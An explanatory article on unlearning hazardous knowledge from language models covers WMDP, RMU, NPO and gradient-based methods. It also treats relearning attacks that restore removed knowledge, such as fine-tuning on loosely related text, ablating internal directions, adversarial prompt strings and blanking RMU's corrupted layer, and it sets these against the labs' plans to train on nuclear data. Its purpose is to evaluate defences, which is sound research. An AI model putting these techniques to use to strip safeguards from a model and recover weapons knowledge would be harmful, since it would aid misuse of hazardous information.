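# Relearning Attacks and Tamper-Resistant Unlearning of Hazardous Knowledge

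## What unlearning is meant to do, and why classified nuclear data raises the question

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. The idea began with privacy. European law lets people demand that a company erase their records, but a model trained on those records may still reproduce them after the company has deleted its copies. More recently, researchers have applied the same techniques to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to remove knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

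A person whose home address leaks mostly wants the model to stop printing it. A government worried about weapons knowledge must also consider that someone could get hold of the model itself and train it a little further to recover the removed material. Researchers call this a relearning attack.

### How a model holds what it has learned

A language model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers in its neural network that are adjusted during training. A fairly small model today has eight billion of them. During training, a program feeds the network a passage, measures how badly the network predicted each token (the loss), and changes every weight slightly to lower the loss. The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step.

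A language model spreads each fact across many weights, and each weight contributes to many facts, so an edit aimed at one piece of knowledge can damage unrelated ones. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to mid-2026, contrasts this with a database, where an administrator can find a row and delete it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a small dataset. It takes far less computation than the original training because the model already has its grammar, general knowledge and most of its skills. Relearning attacks and most unlearning methods are both kinds of fine-tuning, which is much of the reason the subject is difficult.

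### The ideal, and what researchers compute instead

Call the full training dataset D. The forget set F is the part the model should lose. The retain set R is the rest, on which the model has to stay as good as before. If A is the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure, the ideal is

$$U(A(D), F) \approx A(R)$$

In words: take the model trained on everything, apply the unlearning procedure, and arrive at the model that training on R alone would have produced. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the passages, so the same data yields a slightly different model on each run. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models. Exact unlearning makes the distributions identical. A common relaxation, borrowed from the mathematics of privacy, requires that for every set S of possible models

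$$\Pr[\text{unlearned model} \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[\text{retrained model} \in S] + \delta$$

and that the same inequality hold with the two models swapped. At ε = δ = 0 this is exact unlearning again. At ε = 0.1 the probabilities may differ by about ten percent, plus the small slack δ. Other measures of closeness would do as well, according to Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, as long as the thing on the other side of the comparison is always a model retrained without F.

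For a large model, almost nobody can afford to make that comparison. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, call retraining the gold standard and then explain why it is mostly out of reach: it needs enormous computing power and access to the entire original dataset. Researchers therefore minimise a stand-in, which *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives in its usual form:

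$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta; F) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; R)$$

Here θ is the model's weights. The first term shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set F, the second shrinks as it gets better on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. In the crudest version, gradient ascent, the forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign flipped, so each step pushes the model towards wrong predictions on F.

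This formula does not include the retrained model or the effect of further training. A method can minimize the formula, and a few steps of fine-tuning may still return the model to where it started.

### Removal and suppression

A model that fails to answer a question may lack the information, or its weights may still contain it in a form that no longer reaches the output. Unlearning in the strict sense aims to remove the information, but suppressing it can look identical to someone who sees only the model's outputs.

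Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of unlearning. Under behavioural suppression, the model stops producing the material in response to ordinary prompts, but clever prompting may still elicit it. Representation-level attenuation weakens the model's internal traces of the material, but some recovery remains possible. They reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent, both internally and in its answers, to one trained without the forget set.

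A toy example shows why the difference matters so much once a model can be fine-tuned. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) use a network with two weights, f(x) = a · b · x, to show that a tiny change in weights can produce a huge change in output. Changing b by δ changes the output by aδx, which is large whenever a is large. Suppose an unlearning method sets b to zero and leaves a at 1,000. The output is then zero for every input, so questioning the model reveals nothing. But the size of a training step on b is proportional to a, so the first small step of fine-tuning restores most of the output. If both weights had been close to zero, the same fine-tuning would have restored it much more slowly. The two models give practically the same answers but relearn at very different speeds. Real networks have billions of weights,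 and nobody can simply inspect them to find which ones act like a.

Experiments suggest that existing unlearning methods tend to leave much of the targeted information in the network. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested twelve methods on image classifiers. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features, to find the features specific to a class of images that the network had supposedly forgotten. Then they turned those features back up while the network was running, without retraining it. For most of the methods, the network could again recognize a large share of the images in that class. Image classifiers are much simpler than language models, so the result doesn't settle whether the same is true of weapons knowledge, but it shows that a network can pass the usual output tests with the information largely intact.

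Some researchers deliberately aim for suppression. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes it as the pragmatic choice because true removal often means altering all of a model's weights, and complete erasure is hard to guarantee. Yoon and colleagues accept suppression as a goal but object to calling it unlearning. Their examples include WMDP, the field's multiple-choice benchmark for hazardous knowledge, where a method succeeds by lowering a score. They also point out that "hazardous knowledge" is a policy rather than a dataset, which leaves open whether a model that is to forget bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or the relevant chemistry too.

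Alkhatib and colleagues go further and argue that the retraining ideal is the wrong target. They would rather have a model that trained on a person's data but is certified not to reveal private facts about them than one that never trained on the data but might still reveal such facts. The certificate is a statistical bound on how often the model produces the unwanted output. This seems reasonable to like-minded critics of the ideal and to many users for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers. But the bound applies only to one fixed model, and to test questions drawn from the same source as those used to calibrate it. It no longer holds when someone downloads the weights and trains them, because they then have a different model and choose their own questions.

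### An attacker who holds the weights

When a company offers a model over the internet, it can keep defences outside the model. It can filter answers, watch for suspicious accounts and close them, or withdraw the model if a weakness turns up. An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, run and change, has none of these defences. In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson of Princeton warn that once a developer releases a model with nuclear information in its weights, "you can't take it back".

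So the attacker can run the model privately, inspect its internal activity, and fine-tune it as many times as they like, with any data and any learning rate. If an attempt ruins the model, they can start again from a fresh copy. They can read the paper that describes the defence and design an attack around it (an adaptive attack). They can also wait five years for somebody to publish a better technique, whereas the defender has only one chance to protect the model, before release.

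*DETER* (November 2026) describes unlearning applied after training as often brittle, with performance on the removed subject recovering after relatively little fine-tuning. Shankar and colleagues report that most published evaluations have assumed a much weaker opponent, who can only type prompts and read replies. They conclude that hazardous knowledge calls for true forgetting, and that none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves it.

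That verdict uses a very strict standard. A method that falls short of equivalence with a retrained model might still make recovery so slow or expensive that few attackers would bother. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard when the attacker can change the weights. How much is enough depends on the secret and on who wants it, since a state with its own computing centres may easily manage an effort that would stop a hobbyist.

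What the attacker trains on also matters. In the usual experiment, the attacker fine-tunes the model on text about the subject that the defender removed. Someone seeking nuclear secrets presumably doesn't have them, so they would have to train on open physics and engineering texts, or on whatever fragments they already hold, and hope that the model recovers other facts too. The attack leaks information only if the model produces facts that the attacker didn't supply.

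### The weapons laboratories start training models

This is a practical concern for nuclear weapons because the United States government is now preparing to train models on weapons data.

The Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories do the scientific work on the American nuclear arsenal. They answer to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy. In December 2025, Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* announced that the three had built a shared prototype model called Chandler. Each laboratory has data it can't easily share with the others, so they used federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends out only the updated weights. Software averages the copies into a single model, which is the starting point for the next round. A written agreement permits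 the laboratories to exchange weights.

There is no public statement that Chandler was trained on nuclear secrets. The slide deck *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) lists the starting models and the training data. The team started with Meta's openly available Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion weights, and later used a 30-billion-weight Nemotron model from NVIDIA. One dataset was about two billion tokens of scientific papers from arXiv, which let the team compare federated training with ordinary training. The other was "actual data from three labs", including about 150 million tokens at Sandia in the first batch. Carlson mentions proprietary data that isn't on the internet, but never calls it classified. The project's purpose does concern weapons, though that is little evidence of what was in the training data. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*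 gives the purpose as "ND applications", where ND is Sandia's usual shorthand for nuclear deterrence.

NNSA's plans are more explicit. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funds Chandler, told Sandia Lab News that the agency will need a lasting ability to "train, and consistently retrain, AI models with our classified datasets". That same December, NNSA asked industry what it could offer for fine-tuning, training and running models in classified settings, and how to combine general-purpose AI with models built on NNSA's own data, according to a summary on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, *Transformational AI Capabilities for National Security* (2025). In March 2026 The Decoder reported that the Pentagon was planning secure environments where AI companies could train models on classified data, which models until then could read but not be trained on.

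On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, for "Secret/Restricted Data" information. It is the first cloud authorized across the whole agency to process such material, and it will house NNSA's first work under the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for applying AI to science. The system will put classified weapons data and AI work in the same place, although NNSA did not say that anyone will train a language model on Restricted Data there.

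The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Under a doctrine known as "born secret", this information is classified from the moment it exists, no matter who works it out.

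The nuclear classification applies to facts. The federal regulation in the eCFR (the government's online edition) defines information as facts, data or knowledge "as opposed to the medium in which it is contained", and a model's weights are one such medium. Zhang and Henderson think the weights could themselves be born secret if the public could retrieve nuclear information from them.

A laboratory knows which documents it has marked as classified, so it can specify a forget set far more precisely than a researcher who wants a model to forget "dangerous biology". Yet even perfect unlearning, equivalent to retraining the model without those documents, might not be enough. Zhang and Henderson recall the 1979 case of Howard Morland, who worked out an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public sources. A court then barred his magazine from printing it. A model that never saw a classified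 page might in principle do something similar. Every capable public model already carries that risk, so unlearning could only hope to remove the extra risk from the laboratories' own files.

Retraining is an alternative to unlearning, and for a model made the way Chandler was, it takes little compute. Carlson reports that further training of the 8-billion-weight model on the full set of papers took 45 hours on four NVIDIA chips. A laboratory could go back to the public Llama weights and repeat the run without the classified files. Unlearning becomes attractive if the secrets went in during a much larger training run, or if the laboratory wants to release a model that keeps some general skill it picked up from them, such as a better feel for difficult physics. But the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend also requires removing any skill that came only from the forget set, so a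 model that lost the facts but kept such a skill would not meet it.

These announcements make it likely that models trained on weapons secrets will exist, though none includes a plan to release one. Somebody will probably ask eventually whether a copy could leave the classified network after unlearning. To declassify that copy, an official would have to find that its weights no longer contain or reveal classified information, even to the attacker described above. The question is whether anyone can remove the information well enough to justify that finding.

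## The first attempts to remove weapons-related knowledge, 2024

Until early 2024, most tests of how much a model knew about weapons were private, so outside researchers could not easily check whether an unlearning method had removed that knowledge. In March 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced a public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and a method for making a model fail it. Most later work on removing hazardous knowledge uses the test.

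### A test built from proxies

WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The evaluator prompts the model with a question and its options, then checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability as the next token.

A public exam on how to make weapons would help people make them, so the question writers covered material close to the dangerous knowledge instead. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that organized the work, describes the contents in its announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, as information that correlates with hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it, or forms one component of it. Experts flagged any question they thought too sensitive, and two more specialists checked each biology and chemistry question. Lawyers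 then reviewed the set against American export controls.

This process removed 122 biology questions, which Li and colleagues kept as a private test. The model Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous knowledge, though only for biology.

Despite its name, WMDP has no nuclear section. One would probably be hard to publish, since under the "born secret" doctrine a question too close to weapons design could itself be Restricted Data. WMDP results therefore apply to nuclear secrets only by analogy. The analogy is loose because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that were probably already in the models' training data, whereas a weapons laboratory's secrets would appear in a small number of internal documents.

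### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which flips the sign of the training loss on the forget set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here x is the start of a passage (or a question) and y is what follows. A model with weights θ assigns probability π_θ(y | x) to y after x, and 𝔼 is an average over the forget set F. Training lowers the loss, so it lowers the probability of the forbidden text.

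This loss is a problem because it has no lower bound. As a probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity. Zhang and colleagues use a small classifier to show that each training step keeps moving the weights by about the same amount, even after the classifier has stopped predicting an example's label. In a language model, these updates also damage unrelated abilities, and the model soon produces gibberish. The researchers call this catastrophic collapse.

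They observed it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers first fine-tune a model on the biographies and then try to make it forget some of them. Because the authors are fictitious, it takes little compute to train a comparison model that never saw the forgotten biographies. Such a model is the gold standard for judging unlearning, but is impractical to train for most real data. Under gradient ascent, the model briefly became more like the comparison model and then much less like it, because it stopped answering in sentences, which a model that had never read about an author would still do.

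Gradient difference adds a retain term, weighted by λ as in the general formula of the previous section:

$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = L_{\text{GA}}(\theta) - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in R}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Gradient difference is named for its training step, which combines the gradients of the ordinary losses on the forget data and the retain data with opposite signs. The retain term usually helps preserve the model's other knowledge, but the forget term still has no lower bound, so the two continue to conflict.

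This family of methods did badly on weapons knowledge. Li and colleagues tried LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with training on unrelated answers and a term that protects ordinary text. The model they tested, Zephyr, kept most of its hazardous knowledge but lost its ability to hold a conversation. Its biology score fell only from 63.7% to 59.5%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of school and university subjects, fell from 58.1% to 44.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades a model's conversation from 1 to 10, fell from 7.33 to 1.00.

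### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to avoid the collapse. They started from direct preference optimization, a common way of training chatbots on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats each passage in the forget set as a rejected answer and drops the preferred one:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta} \, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

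π_ref is the model as it was before unlearning, which stays fixed, and β is a positive number that the researcher chooses. Call the ratio of the two probabilities r. It starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The 1 inside the logarithm gives the loss a floor, because the loss can't go below zero however small r becomes.

Differentiating the loss shows how this changes the training. Each passage gets the same push as under gradient ascent, multiplied by

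$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start r = 1, so w = 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. If β = 1 and the passage has become a hundred times less likely than at the start, w is about 0.02 and further training barely lowers the passage's probability. If β is very close to zero, w stays near 1 and NPO is almost the same as gradient ascent.

Zhang and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that NPO moves toward collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. On TOFU, it was the first method to give reasonable results when half or more of the biographies had to be forgotten, while earlier methods already struggled with a tenth. But the experiments used fictitious authors and synthetic data, and didn't include weapons knowledge or an attacker.

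NPO may also fail to remove a secret thoroughly, because its loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the forbidden text. Once that probability is low, training changes the weights less, regardless of what they still contain. In the two-weight network from the previous section, setting b to zero and leaving a at 1,000 would count as success.

### Representation misdirection

Li and colleagues developed a different method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's internal computations. A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for all other text.

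The method first draws a random direction u, a vector of length one, and keeps it fixed. The forget loss is

$$L_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \big\| M_\theta(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|^2\right]$$

In this formula, x is a hazardous passage of n_x tokens, and t is one of them. M_θ(t) is the list of activations that the model being trained computes for t at one chosen layer, and the number c sets the size of the target. The double bars with the exponent mean the squared distance between two lists of numbers. Lowering this loss moves the activations for every hazardous token towards the same meaningless point.

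The retain loss has the same shape, but its target is the original model:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{n_x} \sum_{t \in x} \big\| M_\theta(t) - M_0(t) \big\|^2\right]$$

M_0(t) is what the untouched model computes for the same token, so the retain loss penalizes any change on ordinary text. Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss. α was large, at 1,200 for Zephyr.

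For Zephyr, Li and colleagues applied the loss at the seventh of 32 layers and updated weights only in the fifth, sixth and seventh. The biology forget set consisted of the research papers behind the WMDP questions, and the cybersecurity set consisted of passages from the code-sharing site GitHub. The researchers did not train the model on the questions themselves. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

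CUT, the first version of RMU, pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice in the subject. Li and colleagues then found that a random direction did just as well, because the method worked by making activations so large that later layers could not process them. They simplified the method accordingly. RMU therefore seems to disrupt the model's use of hazardous knowledge much more than it removes that knowledge.

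"The WMDP Benchmark" describes collections of harmless biology and computing texts prepared for the retain set, but reports that RMU worked better with general Wikipedia articles. It explains that a retain set too similar to the forget set could teach the model the unlearned material again. This was an early hint that related but harmless text could bring the knowledge back.

### What RMU achieved

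By the standard of a question-and-answer test, the results were far better than anything before.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

The overall MMLU score doesn't show the larger drops in ordinary academic subjects closely related to the hazardous knowledge. Yi-34B's score fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on the exam's virology questions and from 84% to 46% on computer security. Its college biology score fell less, from 88.9% to 84.0%.

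Li and colleagues also ran RMU on some harmless school and university subjects. Their physics experiment is the closest the paper comes to testing the removal of nuclear knowledge. With physics textbooks as the forget set, Zephyr's physics score fell from 38.8% to 27.0%, while its mathematics score, which was supposed to be preserved, fell from 34.6% to 29.2%. The side effect was larger when they removed law, as the score in the related subject of jurisprudence fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. A laboratory that wanted to remove weapons physics and keep the rest of physics would need a more selective method.

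In its announcement, the Center for AI Safety said that unlearning methods remove hazardous knowledge "from the model altogether", unlike safeguards that only teach a model to refuse. The paper reports two experiments in support of this claim.

In one test, Li and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. The researchers concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

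In the other, they used GCG, an automated search for strings of odd text that make a model answer questions it would normally refuse. The search got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps. It had drawn only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours. They tried only one question from each subject, so this is more an example than a measurement of the unlearned model's resistance.

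I would not give the probes much weight as evidence of removal either.

A probe reads activations, and RMU scrambles those from the seventh layer on. RMU never changes the weights of the 25 later layers, so any facts stored there remain.

### Early warnings

Li and colleagues raised a similar doubt themselves, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it" because it alters only three layers. To test this, they applied unlearning to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr is based, and then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set until the loss stopped falling. Its WMDP cybersecurity score recovered. They concluded that RMU cannot prevent such relearning and does not reduce the risk from models whose weights are public.

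The experiment used the first version of the method, on one model and one subject. It also gave the attacker the entire forget set, so some of the recovered score may come from facts the model learned afresh. The result therefore shows that RMU doesn't stop a model from relearning the subject, but not how much of that knowledge stayed in the weights after unlearning.

"The WMDP Benchmark" proposes RMU for models that a company runs on its own servers. The company can apply unlearning just before customers use the model, even after a customer has fine-tuned it, and nobody outside can then train the result. For downloadable models, the paper says attackers can "trivially" put the information back. It never offers RMU as a reason to release weights that had held real secrets.

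A month before WMDP appeared, *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) showed that a model can do well on a favourable unlearning test and still retain knowledge it was trained to forget. The paper examined a version of Meta's Llama 2 that two Microsoft researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, by fine-tuning it on text in which generic terms replaced the names and details of the books. The original evaluation used a "familiarity" score, GPT-4's rating of how much the model's continuations of a passage drew on the Harry Potter world. Unlearning had cut that score by 77%.

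Lynch and colleagues found that the unlearning had some robustness. The model stayed less familiar with Harry Potter than the original Llama 2 when they asked in Spanish or Russian, and prompts designed to bypass its training increased its familiarity only modestly. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences from the first three books, about a tenth of the whole series, had a larger effect and made it nearly as familiar with Harry Potter as the original.

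The strongest evidence against the unlearning came from ordinary trivia questions, without any attack. The unlearned model answered them about as well as the original, and did slightly better on short-answer questions. The unlearning had taught it to avoid the vocabulary of Harry Potter, which is what the familiarity score measured. Probes could also read the answers to easy questions from its activations as accurately as from the original model's.

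Probes found the knowledge in the Harry Potter model but not in RMU models. Fine-tuning raised the scores of both, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed.

### Why a score near 25% is ambiguous

Suppose a model's weights hold the answers to a share k of the questions, and a share r of those answers reach the output. The model gets these right and guesses the rest. Its expected score is then

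$$s = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{3}{4}\,k\,r$$

The score depends only on the product of k and r, so a model scores 25% whether it has lost every fact (k = 0) or kept every fact but none can reach the output (r = 0).

Zephyr's biology results show how wide the range is. Its original score of 63.7% implies that it could produce the answers to about 52% of the questions. After RMU, its score of 31.2% implies about 8%. The model may have lost most of the facts and still be able to state all of those that remain, or it may have lost none and still be able to state about one in six. Either would produce the same score. This calculation is crude, since a test-taker can sometimes rule out a silly option without knowing the answer, but a more realistic one would have the same problem.

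Nor is 31.2% really chance. With 1,273 questions, luck alone would usually keep a guessing model within two or three points of 25%.

Changing the questions can reveal some of what a multiple-choice score misses. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reported that simple changes to the prompt raised the scores of models treated with RMU or LLMU, and *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) argued for testing free-form answers as well. Li and colleagues themselves warned that relying on WMDP alone could give "a false sense of model safety". But all such tests measure only the model's output. Shankar and colleagues make the same criticism of WMDP and similar benchmarks, which they say measure suppression well but cannot certify removal.

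To estimate k, an evaluator has to raise r without supplying any of the missing facts. One way is to run a relearning attack and then ask only about facts that were not in the attack's training text. If the model answers correctly and could not have inferred the answers from that text, the facts were already in its weights before the attack.

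## Relearning from small or loosely related data, 2024–2025

Between June and October 2024, three research groups fine-tuned unlearned models on text that did not contain the answers they later tested for, and the models recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge. Earlier attacks had mostly trained the model on the forbidden material, so nobody could tell whether the model had kept the facts or learned them again.

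### Teaching a fact and recovering it

When an attacker trains an unlearned model on forbidden documents and then asks about those same documents, the amount of training needed measures how hard it is to teach this model the material. A model that had never seen the documents would also learn from them. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that a count of training steps or examples therefore means little without a reliable baseline.

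If the attacker instead trains on text that neither contains nor implies the answers, any facts that return must have come from the weights. In the previous section's formula, this training can raise only r, the share of retained answers that reach the output, and not k, the share of answers that the weights retain. The score after training is therefore a lower limit on k.

An attacker can't train a model on nuclear secrets they lack, so the only relevant test for such secrets is whether the model recovers held-out facts, which are facts that the developer tried to remove and that the attacker's text leaves out. How hard it is to teach a model the removed facts matters more for something like WMDP's biology questions, because an attacker can download many of the underlying papers.

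Tests that reteach the forgotten material are still common. In *BLADE* (2026), researchers fine-tuned each unlearned model for one pass over the forget set, the biographies of fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a similar test that also includes the right baseline, a model retrained without the biographies. The paper's method resisted relearning better than gradient ascent or NPO, but not as well as the retrained model, so some trace of the biographies probably remained.

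A score can also rise because fine-tuning repairs a model that unlearning damaged. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) covers relearning attacks on unlearned versions of four models. Scores recovered most after RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. On Zephyr, the score rose by 27.8 percentage points from near chance. In another case, though, fine-tuning partly repaired a badly damaged model without restoring the targeted knowledge. Evaluators therefore also need to check scores on unrelated subjects.

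### Jogging a model's memory with public text

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the attack and called it benign relearning. The attacker fine-tunes the unlearned model on text that doesn't directly answer the question being tested. The attack succeeds on that question if the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly, and the fine-tuned model answers it well again. The attacker has neither the original model nor the whole forget set. They only need to be able to fine-tune the unlearned model, either with its weights or through a commercial fine-tuning service.

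In their cleanest experiment, the researchers trained Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on TOFU's author biographies, then used gradient ascent to make it unlearn ten of the authors. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only one book by each author, and asked it for the others. After training on text about the novel "Promise by the Seine", the model could again give the title of its author's other book, "Le Petit Sultan".

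In a similar test, Llama 2 was made to unlearn Harry Potter, then trained on one of the novels with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model again answered "Hermione Granger". On both tasks, the attack worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often the longer the unlearning went on.

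Hu and colleagues trained a plain copy of Phi-1.5, which had never seen the biographies, on the same questions and answers to check that this text did not contain the missing titles. The plain copy never produced a missing title, while the unlearned model produced 40% of them after 30 steps of the same training and 20% after 60.

The drop from 40% to 20% matters to a real attacker. With too much training, the model began to produce made-up titles that resembled the one in the training text. The Harry Potter model gave the right answer after 400 steps but gave "Dolores Umbridge" after 1,600. A researcher who knows the correct answer can report the best step, but an attacker who doesn't know it must find another way to choose between models that give different answers. For a technical secret, the attacker might check the answers with a calculation or an experiment, which is still much easier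 than starting from nothing.

Hu and colleagues then tried relearning from text that anyone could find. To test hazardous knowledge, they took 15 WMDP questions and had GPT-4 write at least 800 words per question of general background on the organisms, proteins or software mentioned in each. They told GPT-4 to leave out the answers, and a second step removed any that remained. They attacked versions of Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning by gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO or one of two other methods. The attack needed only one or two passes over the background text.

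The test used 70 WMDP questions with the answer options removed, and GPT-4 graded the written answers from 1 to 10. The following results are for Zephyr after unlearning with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights.

| Unlearning method | Original model | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
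| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

In one example, relearning from two public health articles about influenza raised the unlearned model's grade on a question about the virus from 1 to 8, the same as the original model's.

The unlearned models often wrote gibberish, and a grader will give a fluent answer a better mark even if it is wrong, so part of the rise in these grades may come from the models writing ordinary English again. Regained fluency is a less likely explanation for the rise in multiple-choice scores. After gradient ascent, the model scored 24.7%, which is chance level. Training on nonsense text left it at 25.1%, while training on the background text raised it to 47.8%, and training on a German version of that text raised it to 43.8%.

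The remaining weakness is that Hu and colleagues didn't train a model that had never learned the material on the WMDP background text, as they had with the book titles. GPT-4 wrote that text around particular WMDP questions, and its own filter was the main protection against leaked answers, so some of the gain could come from the text teaching the model new information rather than restoring what it had unlearned.

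Their Harry Potter copyright experiment used even more general text. They trained Llama 2 to memorize paragraphs from one of the novels, used unlearning to remove them, and then trained the model on a short encyclopedia-style profile of Harry, Ron and Hermione written by GPT-4. The model again completed some of the novel's sentences word for word. In this experiment they did run the control, and training a plain Llama 2 on the profile did not help it reproduce the novel's wording.

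RMU behaved differently from the other methods. The background text brought Zephyr's multiple-choice score from 30.9% back to 48.1%, compared with 51.8% before unlearning, but the grade for written answers rose only from 1.89 to 2.24, and most of those answers were one token repeated. Blanking out the layer that RMU had corrupted before relearning raised the grade to 4.84, but the multiple-choice score reached only 40.3%. An attacker who treats RMU like any other method may therefore get a model that can pick the right option but can't explain it, while one who has read the RMU paper can blank out the layer first and get better written answers.

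### Ten pieces of general biology, and no training at all

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) attacked the RMU version of Zephyr published by RMU's inventors. For comparison, they trained two more versions of Zephyr, one using NPO with a retain term and the other using direct preference optimization (DPO), here ordinary safety training that teaches a model to refuse. If unlearning removes knowledge and safety training only hides it, the unlearned models should have been much harder to break than the DPO model.

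| WMDP biology score (original model: 64.4%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuned on 10 general biology examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuned on 5 examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Certain internal directions removed | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| A few critical weights removed | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| An optimized string placed before each question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

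The ten examples, which the paper's abstract calls "unrelated", came from WMDP's retain set for biology, a collection of general biology papers that doesn't overlap with the forget set. They were about biology, but not about the hazardous material. Ten short texts can hardly teach the answers to hundreds of questions on dangerous pathogens. The RMU model's score of 61.6%, corrected for guessing, means that it could again produce about 93% of the answers the original could. Its general ability fell by less than two points. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered completely.

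*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on text from one of WMDP's two main subjects, biology and cybersecurity, brought back removed knowledge in the other, even though text on one subject doesn't teach the other. The models had undergone unlearning that, like RMU, manipulates the activations for forbidden text.

For NPO and DPO, the ten examples were multiple-choice questions with the correct answers, the same format Łucki and colleagues had used to train those two models. DPO had trained its model to refuse hazardous questions in this format, while NPO had only made the correct answers less likely. Part of the DPO model's recovery may therefore come from no longer refusing. The finding still holds, because a model that can answer correctly once it stops refusing has kept its knowledge.

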